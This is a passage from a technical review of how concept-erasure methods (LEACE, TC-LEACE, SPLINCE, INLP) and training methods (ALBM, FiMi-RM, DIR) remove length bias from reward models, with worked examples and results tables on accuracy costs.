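| – with a tube, against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| – without a tube, against images with neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

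LEACE lowered the linear classifier's performance by 0.176, and TC-LEACE cut that loss by 76%, to 0.042. As the theory predicts, most of LEACE's loss (73%) came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. Before erasure, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from these pairs, and the measured loss was 0.128. The formula overestimated the loss because an eraser fitted to one group of patients achieves guardedness only approximately on others. With two other vision models, LEACE lowered performance by 0.169 and 0.170, and TC-LEACE again removed about three quarters of the loss.

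Some of the original accuracy came from a shortcut. The linear classifier detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones, which suggests that it partly detected the tube. After LEACE, treated cases were much harder to detect than untreated ones, so the erasure removed more than this advantage. LEACE also did worse than TC-LEACE on pairs with no tube in either image, where the shortcut can't help.

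The neural network lost little under either method, since information about the diagnosis survived in nonlinear form, which a linear reward head couldn't use.

TC-LEACE should reduce the linear classifier's AUROC for the tube to 0.5 within each diagnosis, but the result was 0.624. The eraser had to estimate one of its two directions from only about 100 training images with a tube and no pneumothorax. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the same embeddings they released, the linear AUROCs within the two diagnoses were 0.502 and 0.483 for TC-LEACE and 0.564 and 0.530 for LEACE. The LEACE values stay above 0.5 because, by the theorem, LEACE must leave some trace of the tube.

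To see how the cost varies with association, they used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as smiling or wearing a necktie. In each of 85 pairs of labels, they treated one as the task and the other as the attribute to erase, and they repeated the test with four vision models. The association between paired labels ranged from 0 to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones.

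Most label pairs were weakly associated, and LEACE caused little loss on them. The part of the loss from image pairs with different attribute values averaged 0.011 to 0.014, depending on the vision model. It was 0.031 to 0.039 in the most strongly associated third of label pairs, where the mean absolute β was 0.226. The formula predicted these losses from the original embeddings with an average error of about 0.003, compared with 0.014 for a regression on β alone.

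TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of this loss in the most strongly associated third of pairs. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the weakest third, probably because it removes up to two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the test that He and colleagues had set in advance, with p-values of 0.056 to 0.109 after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence for TC-LEACE therefore comes from strongly associated pairs, and mainly from one pair of medical labels.

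### A worked example with quality and length

Applying these results to reward models is an inference, because quality and length are not binary labels, rankings compare responses to the same prompt, and the reward head may stay frozen. But the algebra requires only a linear score and a correlation, so we can use a simple mathematical model to work out what would follow.

Suppose quality q and length l are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and a correlation of 0.5. The hidden state contains both, and the reward model computes r = q + 0.5l. It therefore gives the longer of two equally good responses a higher score.

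**Global erasure** subtracts from r its regression on length. The covariance of r with l is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the new score is

r' = q + 0.5l − l = q − 0.5l

The edit subtracted a full point per unit of length, although the model's bonus for length was only half a point. The other half point came from quality, which rises with length. Among equally good responses, the edited model scores the shorter one higher, and it penalizes length relative to quality as strongly as the original model rewarded it. With only two features, q − 0.5l is the only linear score, up to scale, that is uncorrelated with length. LEACE and ablation along the covariance vector therefore give the same ranking, and refitting the head does not change it.

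**Within-quality erasure** removes only the part of length that quality doesn't predict, l − 0.5q. This has variance 0.75 and a covariance of 0.375 with r, so the slope is 0.5:

r' = q + 0.5l − 0.5(l − 0.5q) = 1.25q

The result is a multiple of q, which ranks responses by quality alone.

The differences in q and l between two independently drawn responses are also normal, with the same correlation of 0.5. Accuracy then depends only on the correlation ρ between the score and whatever determines the labels. A result of Sheppard's, restated in *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (2026), gives the probability that two such differences have the same sign:

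accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For the original reward and labels that follow quality, the covariance is 1.25 and the standard deviation of r is √1.75 = 1.323. The correlation is therefore 0.945 and the accuracy 89.4%. The other cases work the same way:

| Score | Accuracy if labels follow q | Accuracy if labels follow q + 0.5l |
|---|---|---|
| Original, q + 0.5l | 89.4% | 100% |
| After global erasure, q − 0.5l | 83.3% | 72.7% |
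| After within-quality erasure, 1.25q | 100% | 89.4% |

If annotators reward length exactly as the model does, global erasure lowers preference accuracy by 27.3 points. A perfect measure of quality would score 10.6 points below the unedited model on the same labels, so 10.6 points of the drop come from removing the length shortcut. The other 16.7 points come from losing information about quality, because the edited model misorders pairs that a pure quality score would order correctly.

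If the labels follow quality, accuracy falls by only 6.1 points, even though the edit reverses the same 27.3% of pairs in both cases. It corrects the 10.6% that the length bonus had got wrong, but gets wrong another 16.7% that had been right. The damage to quality is the same in both cases, but the corrected pairs hide most of it in the accuracy figure.

It helps to see where the errors fall when labels follow quality:

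| Score | Better response is longer (two thirds of pairs) | Better response is shorter (one third) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 68.2% |
| After global erasure | 75.0% | 100% |
| After within-quality erasure | 100% | 100% |

Global erasure fixes every error on style-conflict pairs but creates new errors on pairs where the better response is longer. Pairs of equal length would reveal neither effect, because all three scores rank them by quality. The Normal split of RM-Bench, whose pairs match in style, could therefore miss the new errors. If Easy accuracy fell below Hard accuracy after the edit, that would suggest the eraser had removed too much.

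The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value in preference data may be quite different. With the same reward but other correlations, the results are:

| Correlation of q and l | Accuracy if labels follow q: before → after global erasure | Drop if labels follow q + 0.5l: shortcut + quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.2% → 100% | 14.8 + 0 points |
| 0.2 | 86.7% → 93.6% | 13.3 + 6.4 points |
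| 0.5 | 89.4% → 83.3% | 10.6 + 16.7 points |
| 0.7 | 91.8% → 75.3% | 8.2 + 24.7 points |

For this reward, global erasure improves the ranking by quality when the correlation is below about 0.37 and worsens it above that. A stronger length bonus would raise the threshold.

Within-quality erasure does best throughout the example, but it requires knowing q, and preference labels are a poor substitute. Suppose an engineer uses them as the measure of quality when they actually follow q + 0.5l. The eraser then removes only the part of length that the labels don't predict. That part is uncorrelated with r, so the edit leaves the score unchanged, including its length bonus. Task-conditional erasure of a reward model would need quality labels that don't include a length bonus, such as checked answers to mathematics problems.

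### A model that never used length

Global erasure can also harm a reward model that has no length bias. If r = q in the example, the edited score is again q − 0.5l, and accuracy on quality labels falls from 100% to 83.3%. A drop in accuracy after erasure therefore does not prove that the original model's score depended on length.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a related problem with the classifiers that INLP trains. They considered representations with separate features for the concept and the task. Even if the concept features predict the concept perfectly, a maximum-margin classifier will also put weight on task features when they help separate the examples nearest the boundary. Projecting out that classifier's direction mixes the two kinds of feature. Later rounds can't undo the mixing, and enough of them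 can destroy the whole representation.

In their experiments, they trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier didn't use the concept. They then ran INLP and kept the classifier frozen. An eraser that removed only the concept would have left accuracy unchanged.

In one experiment, the concept removed was length, and the task was to detect whether a sentence contained a number word. The researchers had lengthened the sentences with number words so that length was correlated with the task label. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. The same happened when they removed negation words as the concept from a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences, unless negation and the label were uncorrelated. On two sets of tweets, accuracy ended below 60% when the concept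 and the label were correlated.

Stopping early did not solve the problem. When length and the task label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at iteration 27. By then, INLP had made the classifier sensitive to length, which it had not been originally. Changing the length altered its predicted probability by about 25%.

Kumar and colleagues concluded that amnesic probing can wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept. A control with random directions doesn't solve this, because random directions have no particular connection to the task. Their own test would be more informative for reward models. It would mean applying the eraser to a model known not to use length and measuring how much accuracy the model loses.

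LEACE doesn't use margin classifiers, but the correlation between style and quality still affects it. In the worked example, deleting only the length feature would leave q intact, and q still predicts length with a correlation of 0.5. Global guardedness requires removing that correlation too.

### SPLINCE and its limit

One way to protect the task during erasure is SPLINCE, a projection designed by Holstege and colleagues. Like LEACE, it removes the hidden state's covariance with a concept, but it also exactly preserves the hidden state's covariance with a chosen label. Doing both is possible unless the two covariance vectors are parallel.

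For a yes-or-no concept, however, SPLINCE deletes the same direction as LEACE, so the two give identical predictions after an unregularised refit. In the worked example, SPLINCE also ends at q − 0.5l, even with quality as the protected label. Its results can differ from LEACE's in a larger model with a frozen head, where the way the projection adjusts the other features affects the ranking. The theorem still applies, though. He and colleagues note that because SPLINCE preserves the task signal and enforces global guardedness, it must leave a linear trace of the attribute within at least one class. On the chest X-rays, its results for retrained linear classifiers differed from LEACE's by at most 0.009.

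Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found the same on text. They used the biographies of surgeons and nurses from Bias in Bios, 88% of which describe someone of the typical gender for the profession. Their counts give a β of 0.765, almost the same as in the X-rays. Linear classifiers identified the profession with 96.76% accuracy from BERT's original states, 76.55% after LEACE and 76.50% after SPLINCE. In the 2023 experiment, which included all the professions, LEACE lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points after refitting, so the strength of the association seems to matter a great deal. Linear classifiers could also still identify gender within each profession after LEACE, scoring 95.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 98.62 before.

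Pont and Garth recovered most of the lost accuracy, raising it to 94.68%, by changing the representation before applying LEACE. They trained a small neural network to recode the states so that removing gender would remove less information about profession. The score for gender within a profession was 95.77, so the recoding helped the task but did not remove the trace of gender that the theorem predicts. A reward model would need a new head to read the recoded states, and the network would need quality labels, which brings back the problem of labels biased toward length.

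## How much quality response length carries in preference data

In the worked example, whether erasure helped or harmed depended on the correlation between quality and length. Preference data don't reveal that correlation, because annotators record which response they preferred, not how good each one was. But the data show how often the longer response wins, and several groups have measured how accuracy changes when they stop a reward model from using length.

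### How often the longer response wins

The simplest baseline always prefers the longer response, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% on a test set of about 5,000 dialogue pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On Human-155k, a larger pool of preference pairs, the baseline can score at most 59.7%, because the chosen response has fewer characters in 40.3% of pairs (*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, 2026).

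*JudgmentBench* (2026) gives a higher figure. Its outputs were generated at known levels of quality, and the longer output was better in 99.3% of its human comparisons. Annotators preferred the better output 66.9% of the time, so always choosing the longer output would match their choice on about 67% of pairs.

Average lengths often differ much less. In the preference data for Tülu 3, an open language model, chosen responses average 443.9 tokens and rejected ones 441.3, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found averages of 956 and 940 characters in its data and concluded that length alone cannot distinguish chosen from rejected responses. But similar averages can hide a preference for longer responses, because a few very long rejected responses can offset many pairs in which the chosen response is slightly longer.

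The share also depends on how developers select the data. TracIn, a method that estimates how much each training example influences a model, can rank pairs by their value for training. When *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* kept only the top tenth of Human-155k by this ranking, the shorter response won in 80.6% of those pairs.

Under the normal model of the worked example, a 58% share means a correlation of about 0.25 between length and whatever the annotators responded to. Random labelling errors would make this lower than the underlying correlation. If those errors limited even a perfect predictor to 70% accuracy, the underlying correlation would be about 0.42. Some of that correlation could come from annotators rewarding length itself, in which case the correlation between length and quality would be lower. Global erasure began to do harm in the example at a correlation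 of about 0.37, so a 58% share is compatible with erasure being either harmful or harmless.

### Desirability and information mass

Longer responses may win because they contain more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality that an annotator sees in a response into two terms:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability is the probability that the annotator accepts the response. It depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity, and is by definition independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured as conditional entropy, and it rises with the word count.

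They tested both terms, desirability and information mass, on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for which a judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers. To vary desirability, they changed the answers while keeping entropy roughly constant. Pasting an answer three times in a row added words but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Asking for biased, illogical or toxic answers, or for wordy ones full of unrelated detail, also lowered the win rate, while asking for logical answers raised it. When they varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers, detailed answers won most often and concise ones least.

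Twenty-five people also judged the concise and detailed answers. Hu and colleagues ran the comparison once with AlpacaEval's fixed references and once with references in the same 200-word length range as each answer.

| Win rate | People, fixed reference | GPT-4, fixed reference | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.81% | 15.96% | 29.56% | 28.44% |
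| Detailed answers | 61.61% | 65.83% | 56.02% | 55.36% |

Human judges preferred detailed answers 61.6% of the time overall, but 56.0% of the time when the reference answers were of similar length. Matching length therefore removed about half of the preference for detail. The match is loose, since two answers in the same length band can differ by almost 200 words.

Adding length also stops helping at some point. When GPT-4 wrote to a word limit, answers averaging 146 words won 20.73% of comparisons with the original answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose to 71.20% at 708 words, then fell to 66.98% at 913. Entropy kept rising, so Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability.

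Ten reward models also scored the concise, original and detailed answers, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. FsfairX, the model that preferred the false answer about autumn leaves, gave the concise answers an average score of −1.40, the original answers 1.83 and the detailed answers 2.68. People also preferred more detailed answers, so this ordering alone is not evidence of bias.

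The decomposition explains how erasing length could remove real quality, but we can't use it to measure how much. Entropy includes useful and useless information alike, and the additive formula is an assumption.

### Suppressing length on every query

How long an answer readers want depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) expect a request to explain something as if to a five-year-old to favour a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They argue that earlier methods lost accuracy by suppressing length equally for both kinds of query.

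Their alternative, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), puts three linear heads on one language model. One head scores quality, another scores length, and the third reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

r = quality score + p(prompt) × length score

Extra terms in the training loss push the quality score's correlation with token count towards zero, strengthen the length score's correlation with token count, and keep the weight vectors of the two heads that produce these scores close to perpendicular.

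Bu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. They compared ALBM with a standard reward model and two methods that suppress the effect of length for every prompt. One balances the length differences in the training pairs. The other, ODIN, learns separate quality and length heads, then discards the length head. The first three columns below come from their results, and the last two are calculated from them.

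| | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Average of the two groups | Model prefers the longer response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 80.6% | 35.8% | 58.2% | about 74% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 55.7% | 62.8% | 59.2% | about 48% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 54.9% | 61.0% | 57.9% | about 49% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 61.5% | about 60% |

The error rates imply that annotators chose the longer response in about 60% of pairs. A rule that always picks the longer response would therefore score about 60%, only two points below the standard reward model and slightly above both models with uniform suppression.

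Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the second column "length-sensitive", a label they give to any pair whose chosen response was at least as long as the rejected one, without judging whether the question called for a long answer. They take the accuracy losses on these pairs as a sign that suppression ignores a legitimate need for length. But any model that stops favouring length will tend to lose accuracy on them, even if length was only a shortcut for judging quality.

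When the two groups are weighted equally, the length rule loses its advantage and scores 50%. On this measure, balancing the data scores one point above the standard model, and ODIN scores 0.3 points below it. These methods lost accuracy almost entirely because they stopped favouring the larger group. The standard model also preferred the longer response more often than the annotators did, in 74% of pairs compared with 60%.

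The evidence for adaptive treatment comes from ALBM, which had the highest accuracy on both measures and preferred the longer response about as often as people did. But with two other base models, it scored 1.2 and 0.3 points below the standard model. On two other datasets, it scored 1.7 points above the standard model on one and 1.7 points below on the other. It beat uniform suppression in all four tests.

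The loss from uniform suppression varied widely between those two datasets. On Anthropic's dialogues, balancing the data lost 0.1 points and ODIN lost 0.3, although both methods' scores still rose with length. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, each lost more than six points. Bu and colleagues also found that the correlation between human ratings and length varied across four Reddit forums, and that ALBM's reliance on length followed this variation more closely than ODIN's did.

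They then used each reward model to train a language model, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a language model trained on the standard reward. With the reward model trained on balanced data, the language model wrote answers less than half as long, losing 45% of comparisons and winning 25%. With ODIN it lost 31% and won 28%, and with ALBM it lost 28% and won 37%. These results favour keeping some length signal, but GPT-4o may prefer longer answers.

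### Fitting the length curve

Zhao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the same kind of accuracy loss. Their method, FiMi-RM, trains a small network to predict an ordinary reward model's score from the token count alone. It then trains the reward model further on the preference pairs, with a penalty on the correlation between its score and the small network's prediction. Training alternates between the two models, eight steps at a time, so that the small network's predictions stay accurate as the reward model changes.

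The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. A linear eraser can remove the curve's overall slope but not its bend, so scores could be uncorrelated with length across a dataset and still be higher at some lengths than at others.

On Anthropic's test set, FiMi-RM lost accuracy where the chosen response was longer and gained where it was shorter:

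| | Accuracy, all pairs | Chosen response longer | Chosen response shorter | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 67.7% |

Zhao and colleagues argue that the fall in the second column reflects the loss of a shortcut. The equal-weight average rose for both models, which supports their argument. Their best-of-N test also supports it. Each reward model picked one of eight responses, and GPT-4 compared the pick with a fixed reference. With Qwen, FiMi-RM's picks won 76.4% of comparisons and averaged 125 tokens, while the standard model's won 73.8% and averaged 148. With Gemma, FiMi-RM raised the win rate from 65.8% to 67.8% and reduced the average length from 179 tokens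 to 123. If GPT-4 favours longer answers, that would have worked against FiMi-RM.

However, equal accuracy on the two groups is the wrong target if longer responses really are better more often. Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and annotators mislabel 20% of pairs at random. A perfect judge of quality would agree with 86% of the labels where the chosen response is longer and 73% where it is shorter. Closing this 13-point gap would make the judge worse. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the correct correlation between human preference and length may not be zero.

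### Removing biased pairs or removing the bias

Li and colleagues, who planted the false formatting pairs described earlier, also tested filtering such pairs out. The model trained without them no longer favoured bold type or lists, but its accuracy fell on each of four RewardBench subsets, by 3.7 to 7.6 points. They concluded that simply filtering out biased examples weakens a reward model.

This result is puzzling because the planted pairs made up only about 2% of the data and couldn't teach a model anything about quality. One possible explanation is that formatting helps identify the chosen response on RewardBench, where some pairs set a strong language model's response against a weak one's. Random variation between training runs could also have contributed.

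Their own method, Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models (DIR), keeps the biased pairs. It trains a small classifier to tell from the difference between two hidden states which response has more of the style, and trains the reward model to make that classifier fail. Because the classifier is a neural network, DIR also targets nonlinear traces of the style. On the planted data, the resulting model scored bold responses higher in 51.2% of comparisons and lists higher in 52.0%. Compared with the standard model, it gained 6.5 to 8.7 points on three of the RewardBench subsets and lost 5.3 points on the fourth. Training can therefore remove almost all of a reward model's formatting bias without the losses that followed filtering.

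For length, the strength of the penalty mattered a great deal. Raising it tenfold changed accuracy on RM-Bench, whose labels depend on correctness, as follows:

| | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIR, standard penalty | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% |
| DIR, tenfold penalty | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% |

The gain on Hard roughly cancelled the losses elsewhere, so average accuracy hardly changed. The 2.3-point fall on Normal, where both responses have the same style, suggests that the stronger penalty also removed a little quality information. The stronger penalty lowered accuracy on RewardBench considerably and would look like a failure on that benchmark alone, but it had the highest overall score on RM-Bench of all the methods compared.

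### Longer responses without better content

Kim and colleagues provide more direct evidence of a shortcut with the rewrites they used to flag nearly half of a model's pairs as length-biased. They added or removed filler, redundant phrases and repeated sentences, and used a classifier to check that the meaning had not changed. If the classifier worked, extra information can't explain why the rewrites reversed rankings.

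The labels may favor length that adds no quality. In a comparison of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, although preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter most for safety. An eraser that lowered agreement with such labels might still improve the reward model.

*JudgmentBench* tried to measure the effect of length on human annotators by reversing which output was longer. Annotators judged pairs a second time after the weaker output was regenerated to be longer than the excellent one. If the original preference is Q + L, where Q is the contribution of quality and L is the contribution of length, the reversed comparison gives Q − L, and half the difference between them is L. But according to *JudgmentBench*, this still doesn't separate length bias from quality, because the longer versions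 may contain more useful analysis and regenerating an output can change more than its length.

### When preference labels can separate bias from quality

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) give conditions under which the separation is possible in principle. They assume that hidden factors, such as accuracy, tone or length, underlie each response. A set of factors is identifiable if the data determine it up to an invertible transformation, which means that none of its information is lost or mixed with other factors.

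Ng and colleagues' first theorem covers a measurable bias, such as length. It shows that one can recover all the factors that are statistically independent of length, provided that the remaining factors vary enough with it. They define "bias-free" as independent of the measured attribute, so if thoroughness correlates with length, the method treats it as spurious and discards it. The theorem therefore doesn't show how to remove length bias while keeping the aspects of quality that correlate with length.

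The second theorem relies on differences between annotators instead of a measure of the bias. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some subset of the factors, plus noise. Suppose one annotator responds to factors 1 to 4 and another to factors 3 to 5, so they share factors 3 and 4. The theorem gives conditions under which the data identify the shared set. One condition is that annotators vary enough in how they weight the factors.

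The shared set equals the bias-free set only if two further conditions hold: every annotator responds to all the factors that belong to quality, and no spurious factor influences every annotator. If all annotators give longer responses a small bonus, length belongs to the shared set and cannot be distinguished from a part of quality. If even one annotator ignores a factor that does matter, the method drops that factor.

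Ng and colleagues tested only the case where the bias is measured, and they did not test length. On simulated data, the recovered factors matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. On text with a planted sycophantic phrase, their reward model's worst accuracy across test sets was 63%, compared with 47% for a standard one.

For length, the condition on shared factors is hard to meet, because nearly all annotators may mildly prefer longer answers. Collecting more labels from the same people would not help.

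## Removing a length direction from five reward models

Mathematics problems with checked answers avoid some of this difficulty, because responses can be marked right or wrong without relying on anyone's preference. Fein and colleagues used such answers to find a length direction in five reward models. They ablated it, kept the reward head frozen, and measured how well each model still ranked right answers above wrong ones.

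Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training recipe: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Each name includes the underlying language model and its size in billions of parameters. AllenAI-Llama-8B comes from the team behind RewardBench 2. The OpenAssistant project built the fifth model on the language model DeBERTa and released it in 2023. It is much weaker than the other four. Lambert and colleagues found that its accuracy averaged 60.8% on a group of older preference test sets, where guessing gives 50%.

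### Three answers to each problem

The grade-school maths problems come from GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each one 100 times, and Fein and colleagues picked a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to almost three times its length, so each problem had a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer.

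Concise accuracy is the share of problems on which the reward model scores the concise correct answer above the incorrect one. Verbose accuracy is the same share for the verbose correct answer. The model rewards length if verbose accuracy is higher than concise accuracy, and penalises it if verbose accuracy is lower.

The length direction v is the difference of means between verbose and concise correct answers. Because both groups answer the same problems correctly, the method is closer to the within-quality erasure in the worked example than to global erasure. But the design controls only for correctness, so any benefit of the fuller explanation may still lie along v.

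### A bonus in one model and a penalty in four

Ablating v had opposite effects on the old model and the new ones:

| | Concise accuracy | Verbose accuracy | Verbose minus concise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% | +34.2 → +0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% | −11.8 → −3.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% | −13.9 → −3.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% | −25.0 → −6.4 |
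| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% | −7.5 → −5.5 |

DeBERTa lost 37.1 points of verbose accuracy, almost all of which had come from favoring longer answers. When the correct and incorrect answers had similar lengths, the model did no better than chance. It scored 83.7% on the verbose answers because the correct answer was always the one that had been rewritten to be much longer. No one's preference for long answers biased these labels, but a model could still score well on them without judging the mathematics.

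AllenAI-Llama-8B gained 19.3 points of verbose accuracy, while its concise accuracy hardly changed. The model could usually distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but before the erasure its penalty for verbosity often outweighed the difference. Fein and colleagues attribute the penalty to overcorrection from training data that developers had curated to stop reward models from favouring long answers.

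Ablation changes the margin m to m' = m − (w·v)(v·Δh), which explains both results. In a verbose pair, the correct answer lies much further along v than the incorrect one. Ablation therefore removes a length bonus in DeBERTa, where w·v is positive, and a length penalty in the newer models, where w·v is negative. In a concise pair, the two answers lie at about the same point along v, so the margin barely changes.

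The remaining gaps are harder to explain. On the data used to fit v, ablation makes the average verbose state equal to the average concise state, so a linear head must give both groups the same average score. But accuracy also depends on how much the margin between correct and incorrect answers varies. Suppose this margin averages 1 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1 for concise answers and 1.4 for verbose ones. If the margins are normally distributed, accuracy is 84% for concise answers and 76% for verbose ones. Some rewrites may also contain new mistakes, which should lower their scores, and the direction may fit new problems less well than the ones used to find it.

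A penalty on verbose maths solutions does not mean that a model dislikes length in general. On RM-Bench, the Skywork models still favour the more elaborate response, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025):

| | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

One possible reason is that the tests cover different ranges of length. The concise correct chat answers in RM-Bench average about 40 tokens, while the concise GSM8K solutions are 171 words long. A model may reward lengthening a very short answer and penalise padding in a long one, much as the curve that Zhao and colleagues fitted rose steeply at first and then flattened. A single direction with a fixed weight cannot represent a preference that changes sign with length, so removing the penalty on long solutions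 could make a model favour elaborate answers more on RM-Bench. Another possible reason is that RM-Bench also varies Markdown formatting.

### The cost on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues ran the edited models on RewardBench 2 to check whether the edit had damaged them elsewhere. They also tested removing the directions for an answer's position in a list, hedged wording, and stated confidence. The table shows accuracy before and after removing length, then the change in percentage points from the unedited model for each of the other edits.

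| | Length removed | Position | Hedging | Confidence | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% → 24.2% | −2.1 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% → 69.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −1.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% → 85.4% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% → 77.9% | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% → 89.5% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

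Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to check whether the data ruled out a loss larger than their chosen margin of five points. Every model passed, and they conclude from this that the edit does not significantly degrade accuracy.

That margin is too wide to show that the edit reduces accuracy only slightly. It was chosen to match the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, so a model could fall from first place to about fifth and still be close to passing. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points, which raised its error rate from 20.2% to 22.1%, or about one extra error for every eleven it made before. Its test result was significant at the 1% level but not at the 0.1% level. This implies a standard error of about 1.0 to 1.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no loss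 to a loss of about four points.

The benchmark average could hide a larger loss in one domain. Fein and colleagues report 79.8% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, while Malik and colleagues, who weight the six domains equally, report 72.8%. Weighting Malik and colleagues' domain scores by the number of prompts gives about 79%, so Fein and colleagues probably averaged over prompts. In that case, factuality, safety and focus make up about three quarters of the score and mathematics a tenth, so a ten-point fall in mathematics would lower the total by only one point.

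The models also differ in ways the mean does not show. DeBERTa's 2.2-point loss means little, because its accuracy was already near the 25% expected from guessing. The two larger Skywork models lost nothing. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost more accuracy from removing length than from removing any of the other three features, which lowered it by 0.2 to 0.7 points. Those three serve as a rough control, since their directions also come from real text and are removed by the same kind of projection. They suggest that the length direction matters more to this model's ranking than an arbitrary stylistic direction would.

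This doesn't show whether the model lost a shortcut or information about quality. If the wrong answers to some prompts are longer than the right one, a model that penalizes length could get those prompts right without judging content. RewardBench 2 can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't vary style independently of correctness.

After the length edit, the average gap between AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores for right and wrong answers narrowed from 2.81 to 2.49. Fein and colleagues take such narrowing as a sign that the edit removed spurious correlations, but removing real information about quality would also narrow the gap.

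### Testing for more than one length direction

Fein and colleagues ran one round of INLP with logistic regression to test whether length was still readable along other directions. The table shows the AUROC of the classifiers they trained before and after the projection. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 |
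| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 |

In AllenAI-Llama-8B, one direction held nearly all the information about length that a linear classifier could use. The smallest Skywork model was the clearest exception, with an AUROC of 0.770 after the projection. Fein and colleagues infer that this model represents length along several directions.

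INLP itself may account for part of that remainder, since one round can leave the groups with different averages, whereas ablating the difference of means makes the averages equal. The 0.770 may therefore overstate how much length information remains after v is removed.

A classifier's accuracy at reading length is also a poor guide to whether the reward head uses it. Ablating v closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap on the maths problems in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the most length information remained readable, but only about a quarter in Skywork-Llama-8B, where the second classifier did much worse.

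### Why removal can raise the correlation with length

On RewardBench 2, erasing length weakened the link between score and length in only one of the five models. DeBERTa's rank correlation fell, as expected, from 0.611 to 0.067, but AllenAI-Llama-8B's rose from 0.369 to 0.441. The correlation also rose slightly in the three Skywork models, by 0.009 to 0.038, but Fein and colleagues found no clear evidence that those increases were more than chance.

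The reason is that the penalty had been offsetting a positive association in the rest of the score. If L is the length of a response, the covariance after ablation is

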